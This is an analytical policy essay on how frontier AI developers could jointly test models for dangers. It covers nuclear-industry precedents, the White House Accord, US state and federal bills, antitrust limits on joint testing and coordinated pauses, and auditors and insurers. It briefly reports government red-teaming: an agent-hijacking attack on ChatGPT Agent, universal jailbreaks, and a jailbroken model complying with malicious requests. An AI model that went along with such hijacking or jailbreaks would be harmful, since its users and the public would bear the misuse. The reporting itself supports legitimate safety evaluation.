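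Newcomers may also distrust the incumbents. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the big utilities control it and have little wish for new competitors, and that a plant pays about as much in dues as it does for liability insurance. Cohere makes much the same complaint about the leading AI developers.

Two other differences make INPO's task easier. A safer reactor usually produces more electricity, so the owner gets much of the benefit of good maintenance, whereas an AI developer that removes knowledge of viruses from a model gains little from ordinary customers. A reactor also stays in one place, but if a test reveals a new danger in a model whose weights are already on the internet, no regulator can recall all the copies.

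INPO is therefore good evidence that competitors can inspect one another and make the results matter, but only when a powerful regulator backs them. King and Lenox suggest that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders" who can judge a company's performance and have no stake in its success. AI developers have begun to hire such outsiders. The White House Accord gives them a formal role but no power to impose penalties.

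### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

No American rule yet makes passing a shared test a condition of releasing a model. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control:

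- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

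The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Business Standard notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, use different tests and both report success. Gan thinks the audits would not stop the race between developers.

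The external auditor's task is also narrow, because a company's controls can work as intended while its model is still dangerous. The NRC had a similar problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where one of its teams concentrated on management during an inspection in the summer of 1984. According to GAO, the inspection programme did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. In response, the NRC added detailed inspections of the safety equipment. An auditor under the accord could similarly run a shared test on the model, but the accord does not require it.

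Like the early Responsible Care programme, the accord has no penalties or common targets, but it has outside auditors from the start. Their reports will go to each company's own board, whereas INPO's grades go to rivals' chief executives. The companies could still compare auditors' findings at their regular meetings, as far as competition law allows.

For now, lawsuits may put more pressure on the developers than the accord does. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer that ignored a failed shared test would add to its legal risk.

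### California, New York and Illinois

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a framework, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The developer in the example would delay its launch only if it expected about 200 fines of that size.

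Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that large frontier developers must have one every year from 2028. The law takes effect at the start of 2027.

None of these laws requires a developer to pass a shared test, but a developer could make one binding on itself, because California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. If three developers each promised in their frameworks not to release a model that exceeded an agreed score on a common virology test, any of them that released such a model would risk breaking the law. But a developer that expected to fail could loosen its promise first, as long as it published an explanation.

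### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the bill might not cover a company that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

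The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer was doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and each report would start a timetable.

| Time after the report arrives | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or plans to do |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The verifier judges whether this is enough |
| Within 30 days of the report | The developer sends the government a summary with the verifier's opinion, and publishes the report with secrets removed |

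A developer that skipped these steps could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill itself does not require the developer to make the changes the verifier recommends. Later regulations might, although the relevant passage mainly concerns verifiers' licences. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that received a damning report could answer it on time, publish it and keep selling the model.

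A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" here means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible after a new finding. A provisional order could therefore last just long enough for the six-week repair in the example. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

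Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That seems right, because a failed virology test may show that a model would help an attacker without showing that anybody is about to attack. The developer would then face publicity but perhaps no order.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. CBS News reported in September, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, that OpenAI supported the audit requirement but not the whole bill, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on risk reporting and audits. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband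 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If this Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

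If the bill passed, shared tests could gain some legal force through the verifiers. Each verifier would have to tell the government which tests and methods it planned to use before it got a licence, and several could choose the same virology test. The verifiers would need better tests than they have now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a federal plan for regulating AI, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons.

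Developers could pay a joint facility to create those methods, but the facility probably could not act as the verifier. The bill would require a verifier to show its independence from the AI industry, and its subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. A facility that depended on developers for funding would struggle to qualify, even with a good board. It could still publish its scoring methods and give its confidential test questions to licensed verifiers, who would run the tests and report the results.

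## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

American antitrust law doesn't prevent a developer from deciding on its own not to release models that fail a virology test. But if three developers promise one another to do this, that is an agreement between competitors about what they will sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts have long taken to mean unreasonable restraints.

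The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private parties, such as a developer's customers and smaller rivals, can sue too, and a private party that wins normally collects three times its losses.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Agreements that almost always harm customers, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, are illegal per se. The plaintiff has to prove only that competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider whether it did any good. Suppose three developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month for their chatbots to pay for more safety testing. Felstead warns that good intentions would probably not make such an agreement legal.

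Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can respond by showing a benefit, such as a better or cheaper product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with fewer restrictions on competition. Someone suing over a joint virology laboratory would struggle to show any harm, because each developer would still decide for itself what to build, when to sell it and what to charge.

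A restriction that would be illegal on its own may be lawful if it is necessary for a genuine joint project. Lawyers call a restriction without such a project "naked". Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives examples of both kinds of cooperation. More than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers, which seems harmless. But in 2020 the European Commission fined several ethylene buyers a total of €260 million for coordinating their tactics in price negotiations. American courts also treat naked agreements among buyers as harshly as those among sellers.

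Every developer wants biosecurity specialists. Three developers could jointly employ six of them at a shared laboratory, but if they also agreed not to outbid one another for specialists outside the laboratory, they would probably be running a buyers' cartel.

A court may reject safety as a justification for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. A joint laboratory does not need such a defence, since better tests lead to better products and comparable scores help customers choose. Developers that agreed to delay their models would have to argue that competing was too dangerous, which is close to the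 argument the Court rejected.

### Five agreements, from low risk to high

| Agreement | Risk under US law | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a laboratory | Low | Members agree on how little to test, or shut out a rival that cannot compete without the laboratory |
| Publishing a common test | Low | Members promise not to use stricter tests, or design one that a rival's product is bound to fail |
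| Exchanging vulnerability reports | Low | The reports include prices, release dates or product plans |
| Requiring a pass before release | Medium to high | Members set the limit themselves, apply it selectively or punish firms that ignore it |
| Delaying releases together | High | The delay serves no joint project, and no law requires it |

These ratings are estimates, because no court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work. The legal risk rises as an agreement replaces decisions each company would otherwise make alone. It also rises with the companies' combined market share, because customers have fewer alternatives.

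**Vulnerability reports** are safe to share under antitrust law only if they are limited to technical information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement on sharing cyber threat information. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical details unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and distinguished it from sharing information about prices, output, customers or strategy.

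The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The exemption might cover sharing a trick that turns a chatbot into a hacking tool, but probably not sharing the discovery that a model can help someone grow a biological virus. The law has an expiry date, so companies should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

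**A pass requirement** is riskier because it can keep a product off the market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner manufacturer complained that an industry association had twice refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. It alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because it considered the alleged refusal to supply gas a type of boycott that is illegal per se.

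AI developers' joint test could create a similar problem if cloud companies refused to host models that failed it. Some cloud companies also own stakes in leading developers. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A fixed limit, an independent scorer and a right of appeal would make a pass requirement easier to defend.

**Joint delays** carry the most risk, but much depends on how developers arrange them. Felstead compares four versions of the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

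- A developer that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, has made no agreement and has little to fear.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause whenever one of them fails a test risk per se condemnation.
- Each developer could instead sign separately with the same outside auditor and promise to pause if the auditor reported a failure at any of them. The effect on output would be similar, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a plausible argument for the rule of reason.
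- A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

A government could therefore make a pass compulsory, or order a delay, without giving the companies an antitrust exemption.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the first version of this law in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. It covers research, experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that joint work on tests for AI models would probably qualify. Developers that wanted its full protection for a shared laboratory would take these steps:

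1. They sign a written agreement to set up the laboratory.
2. Within 90 days, they notify both the Justice Department and the FTC, naming every party and describing the project's nature and objectives.
3. Within 30 days of the notification, the government publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. The notice does not mean that the government approves of the project.
4. If the membership changes, they file another notification within 90 days.

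Courts must then judge the joint work by the rule of reason, even if the developers never notify anyone. Notification limits the damages they might have to pay. If customers proved that the project had cost them $100 million, they would normally collect $300 million. With notification, they would collect $100 million, plus interest and legal costs. A plaintiff who brought a frivolous case might have to pay the developers' legal costs.

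The protection covers only what the companies disclosed. It does not cover exchanging information about costs, sales or prices unless the project reasonably requires it, nor does it cover dividing up markets or most agreements that restrict what a participant sells. A joint delay would therefore be unprotected, and a promise not to release models that fail a test probably would be too. The government can still sue, and a court can still order the project to stop.

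Since 2004, antitrust law has given special protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards, as long as their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they agreed there.

### Asking the government first

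Companies can also describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, a procedure called a business review. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. A favourable letter does not give the companies immunity, because the department can later change its position and private plaintiffs can still sue.

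The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, received a favourable letter in 2000 for a programme in which energy companies would exchange information about threats to their computers and equipment. The participants had agreed not to share prices, capacity or future plans. A shared AI laboratory with a written contract and similar limits would be a good candidate for such a letter. Felstead suspects that developers have not asked because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more uncertain and more worried about an investigation.

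### European rules on joint research

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows some that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary to achieve it, and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, including those for technical testing. All participants must have full access to the final results, and if they compete with one another, their combined market share generally cannot exceed 25 percent. They lose the exemption if they agree to limit output or sales, with narrow exceptions.

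Three leading AI developers would probably exceed 25 percent. That would not make their laboratory illegal, but they would have to show that it met the general conditions. The rule on access could also cause trouble, because a testing facility has to keep its test questions secret from the developers that pay for them.

Antitrust regulators would be less sympathetic to a joint slowdown. In September 2026, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

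### When carmakers agreed not to outdo one another

Antitrust officials have reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate on safety technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls, which began in 1953. The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents royalty-free. The government alleged that they had also agreed to install new controls only on a date that suited them all.

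The government alleged that the carmakers could have installed a device to capture fumes from the engine's crankcase nationwide on 1962 models, but agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models. It also alleged that in early 1964 they agreed to try to keep exhaust controls off cars sold in California until the 1967 models. That June, California approved devices made by outside suppliers, which triggered a requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own technology.

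The companies denied the charges and settled in October 1969, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology. They also had to license the shared patents to anyone without charging royalties.

Free sharing of patents can spread a good invention quickly. But a carmaker that invented a better device had to let its rivals use it for free, so it had little reason to be first. An AI testing facility that required members to share every safety improvement might weaken their incentives in the same way.

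The European Commission had stronger evidence in a more recent case, because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021, it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory emission tests.

The carmakers had held regular technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more harmful nitrogen oxides, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. For more than five years, from 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated tank sizes and how far a car could travel between refills. They also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

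The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20 percent. It also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the tank's refill opening, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop the dosing software. These projects made the technology cheaper or easier to use without limiting how well any company's cars cleaned their exhaust.

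The same distinction applies to AI. Developers can share a virology test, laboratory and scoring software if each remains free to test more, set a stricter limit, fix faults sooner and advertise that it has done so. An agreement that nobody would run more than 20 hours of hacking tests on a model would be like the carmakers' agreement on their tanks. A joint testing body could end up making such an agreement while trying to keep costs down, so its rules should state that every common test is a minimum.

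### Firms left outside

Cooperation among large companies can also harm competition by shutting out small ones. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a joint buying group could expel a member without automatically breaking the law. The Court would be more suspicious if the group had market power or controlled something that a company needed to compete. A testing club could therefore probably turn away a start-up that had other ways to test its models. If customers or regulators accepted only the club's results, excluding the start-up would be much riskier.

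Rivals can also use a standards vote to keep a product out of the market. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the steel company antitrust immunity. Plastic conduit raised genuine safety questions about toxic fumes, but that did not excuse packing the meeting. Developers that keep their models' weights private could likewise break the law by rigging a standards vote against open models, even if their safety concern was real.

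Critics have accused Anthropic of excluding competitors through Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses the company's Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share sensitive technical information and get access to the model, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system. According to AI Central, an April 2026 ProMarket analysis argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. The analysis also noted that AI companies had previously overstated security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

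The criticism has some merit, because a security company outside the consortium could lose customers to a member that finds flaws faster. But a company acting alone can usually choose its customers, and Anthropic has a good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from the general public. The antitrust case against the arrangement would be stronger if members had helped decide which of their competitors to exclude. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by publishing its membership criteria and explaining why it rejects a company.

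### The missing guidelines

In December 2024, the Biden administration's antitrust officials withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that the officials said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal as an FTC commissioner and now chairs the agency, later said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark", according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

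The old guidelines would have done little to help the leading AI developers. They included a "safety zone" for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market, which the leaders would probably exceed. Another zone covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. With six comparable developers, three could collaborate and still qualify, but if a fourth joined, only two would remain outside and the group would no longer qualify. That rule makes sense for protecting competition, but a testing facility protects the public better when every developer takes part.

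The two agencies began a public inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics submitted a comment suggesting a threshold of 25 percent for joint research, which would probably still exclude the leaders. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by 5 December.

The Justice Department issued guidance on AI in that period, but on a different subject. On 5 November it announced an AI task force whose duties include developing guidance on unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December it published a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge companies' controls over AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations. The article doesn't mention anything in the memo about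 cooperation between competitors.

### The companies ask for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down together. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the industry did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. The requests seem to have grown since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

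Four current and former antitrust officials responded within a week of the essay, and none supported a special exemption.

| Official | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chair | A request for both regulation and an exemption looks like an attempt to keep competitors out |
| Lina Khan | Former FTC chair | Existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products, and AI companies are not exempt |
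| Stanley Woodward | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law seems sufficient, but any developer with a concern can have a meeting |
| Jonathan Kanter | Former head of the same division | Companies can make safe products without coordinating, and the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work |

Woodward was the most open to new guidance. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that the administration was considering updating the government's cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. But Woodward said on 17 September that no developer had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That made the companies' public appeals look less urgent, although Amodei's essay had come out only five days earlier.

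The next day, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that subscribers would get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They may struggle to prove that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. But the case shows that private plaintiffs can sue quickly, whatever federal officials say about safety work.

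### Does legal uncertainty keep developers apart?

Felstead argues that developers may avoid joint testing even if it is legal, because even a successful defense against an investigation or lawsuit would be expensive. Suppose joint testing would save a developer $10 million, but its lawyers see a 1 percent chance that customers would prove losses of $500 million. With triple damages, the expected cost is $15 million, which is more than the developer would save, so it stays out.

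To reduce this fear, Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, and more active use of business reviews. Congress could also exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would create this exemption but still let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead would also amend the 1993 research law to allow joint pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

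Opponents of an exemption reply that the companies can already cooperate enough without one. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

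The opponents have the better case on joint testing. In the example, notification under the 1993 law would cut expected damages from $15 million to $5 million, before interest and legal costs, and make the laboratory worth joining. Felstead offers no example of a joint test that developers abandoned because of antitrust law, though companies rarely publicise such decisions. Joint delays, by contrast, carry a real legal risk that guidance alone cannot remove, because private plaintiffs could still sue even if the agencies said they would not.

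The 1969 and 2021 cases are good reasons not to let companies decide privately when to delay. If a delay is necessary, a law that sets the conditions for every developer would protect the companies from antitrust claims without letting them choose the terms. For a shared laboratory, developers could file the notification and request a business review now. An unhelpful reply would be the first solid evidence that they need Congress to change the law.

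## How industry pooling compares with government laboratories, hired auditors and insurers

Developers can get their models tested without an agreement with one another. A government laboratory could run the virology test at public expense. A developer could hire an outside evaluator, or give access to one funded by donations. An insurer could require the test before covering the developer's accidents. The table compares these options with a shared facility, assuming that no law forces anyone to take part.

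| | Shared facility | Government laboratory | Hired or donor-funded evaluator | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Depends on the board and on who can cut the budget | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | Weak if the tested company pays, better with donations | Strong if the insurer would pay for an accident |
| Expertise | Good, because members can lend specialists | Best on weapons and other secret subjects | Good, but in very small teams | Little in frontier AI so far |
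| Access to models | Good, if membership requires it | Whatever each developer agrees to | Whatever each developer agrees to, but lately quite deep | Whatever the insurer can demand in return for cover |
| Speed | Fast, with permanent staff and software | Fast for an agreed test, slow to hire and expand | Weeks for a simple audit, months for a thorough one | Slow, because policies usually run for a year |
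| Security of funding | Poor without long commitments | Safe from companies but not from budget cuts | Depends on a few clients or donors | Poor, because developers can go without cover |

The favorable assessment of the shared facility rests partly on theory because frontier developers have not yet built one, while government laboratories and outside evaluators already have track records.

### What government testers have found

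In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a web browser on a person's behalf. CAISI's experts combined two new security flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents. An attacker who did the same could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

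The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In December 2025, AISI reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, in every system it had tested. The safeguards were improving, though. Finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

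Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes have found problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. That is better evidence than OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests in 2025, which covered only models already released. But governments publish little about most of their tests, so outsiders can't tell how often developers ignored warnings.

### What government testers depend on

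Both institutes need the developers' permission to test an unreleased model. Axios reported that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer that dislikes the results can let its agreement lapse. CAISI did not need permission for its 2025 study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone could download its models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study.

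Companies also help develop the testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared test data and procedures with NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Microsoft knows how its systems work, so its involvement is sensible as long as CAISI keeps the final test questions to itself.

In return, governments offer knowledge that companies can't easily buy. Microsoft says testing for national security risks requires expertise held only by bodies such as CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with. Private testers might write a good virology test from published research, but most lack clearance to see what a government knows about nuclear weapons.

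The table rates governments lower on independence from politicians because of what happened at CAISI in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became its director and was reportedly pushed out after four days. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A laboratory can measure a model well but have no control over how officials use the score.

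Britain's AISI has far more resources than its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Brundage and colleagues, who put AISI's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that AISI would get another £120 million, almost two years of funding at the earlier rate. This money comes from the government, so developers can't withdraw it, though a future government could.

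### When the tested company pays

An evaluator hired by a developer has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next time. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on this system. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

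For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment suggests that the same auditors can behave very differently under different terms, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone, because the researchers changed several rules at once.

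METR tries to avoid the problem by relying on donations. Its stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies for access, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that wants to see a company's next model may feel pressure not to embarrass the company over the current one.

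Donations also limit how much METR can do. At the end of 2025 it had an estimated 21 to 50 employees. Its arrangement with Anthropic involves six of them, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that evaluators had started work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If five developers each wanted six people, METR would have to provide 30, which is most of its staff unless it has grown a lot.

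In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably withdraw the invitation.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor checked. The levels run from a brief look at one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

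| Level | Typical length | What the auditors should be able to detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Glaring faults in one system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they examine | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
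| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They might run the virology test through an API, read some internal documents and report that they found no evidence of danger. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At level 3, they can look at anything in the company, and at level 4 they also inspect the computing hardware for signs of tampering.

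The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, its authors thought level 3 was very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report among the first level 1 audits.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that money is a small obstacle. Six developers could each buy a level 2 audit for a total of perhaps $6 million, about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic alone spent in 2025. Staff are scarcer, since organisations specialising in safety evaluation probably employed only a few hundred people when the proposal appeared.

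It is also hard for a hired auditor to stay independent if it has few clients. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The proposal suggests that AI might need a looser limit, or that auditors could take other work.

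It also lists other sources of money: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, fees from businesses that use AI in risky fields, and a levy on the industry. Its authors think the evidence is too thin to choose among these, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. For level 3, they do require that the money come from somebody other than the audited company. Several of the authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they know the work well but stand to benefit from more of it.

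### How Underwriters Laboratories outgrew the insurers

UL Solutions grew out of a laboratory that fire insurers backed to limit their own losses. In 1893, William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. Electric light was new, bad wiring caused fires, and insurers had no reliable way to tell which products were dangerous. With their support, Merrill opened a laboratory in 1894 with $350 worth of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, named after the people who decide what an insurer will cover.

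The insurers' interests suited the task well, because they would pay for the fire if the laboratory approved a dangerous cable. But manufacturers soon wanted the laboratory's label because it helped sell their products, and their fees gradually replaced the insurers' money. The laboratory sent inspectors to factories to check that later products matched the ones it had tested. UL Solutions is now listed on the New York Stock Exchange and earns most of its income from the businesses whose products and systems it checks.

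That is the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, yet the label kept its value. This is probably partly because UL has so many customers that losing one matters little. Shops, building inspectors and insurers also relied on the label and would have noticed if approved products kept catching fire. An AI auditor would have only a few very large clients, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen might look safe for years. The later UL, funded by customers' fees, is therefore a poor guide to testing frontier AI. The early UL is more promising, provided that insurers have enough to lose.

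### Could insurers do the same for AI?

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $100 billion. Better testing would halve that chance and cost $200 million a year. The public would save $500 million a year on average. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so testing would save it only $50 million a year, and it has no financial reason to pay for it.

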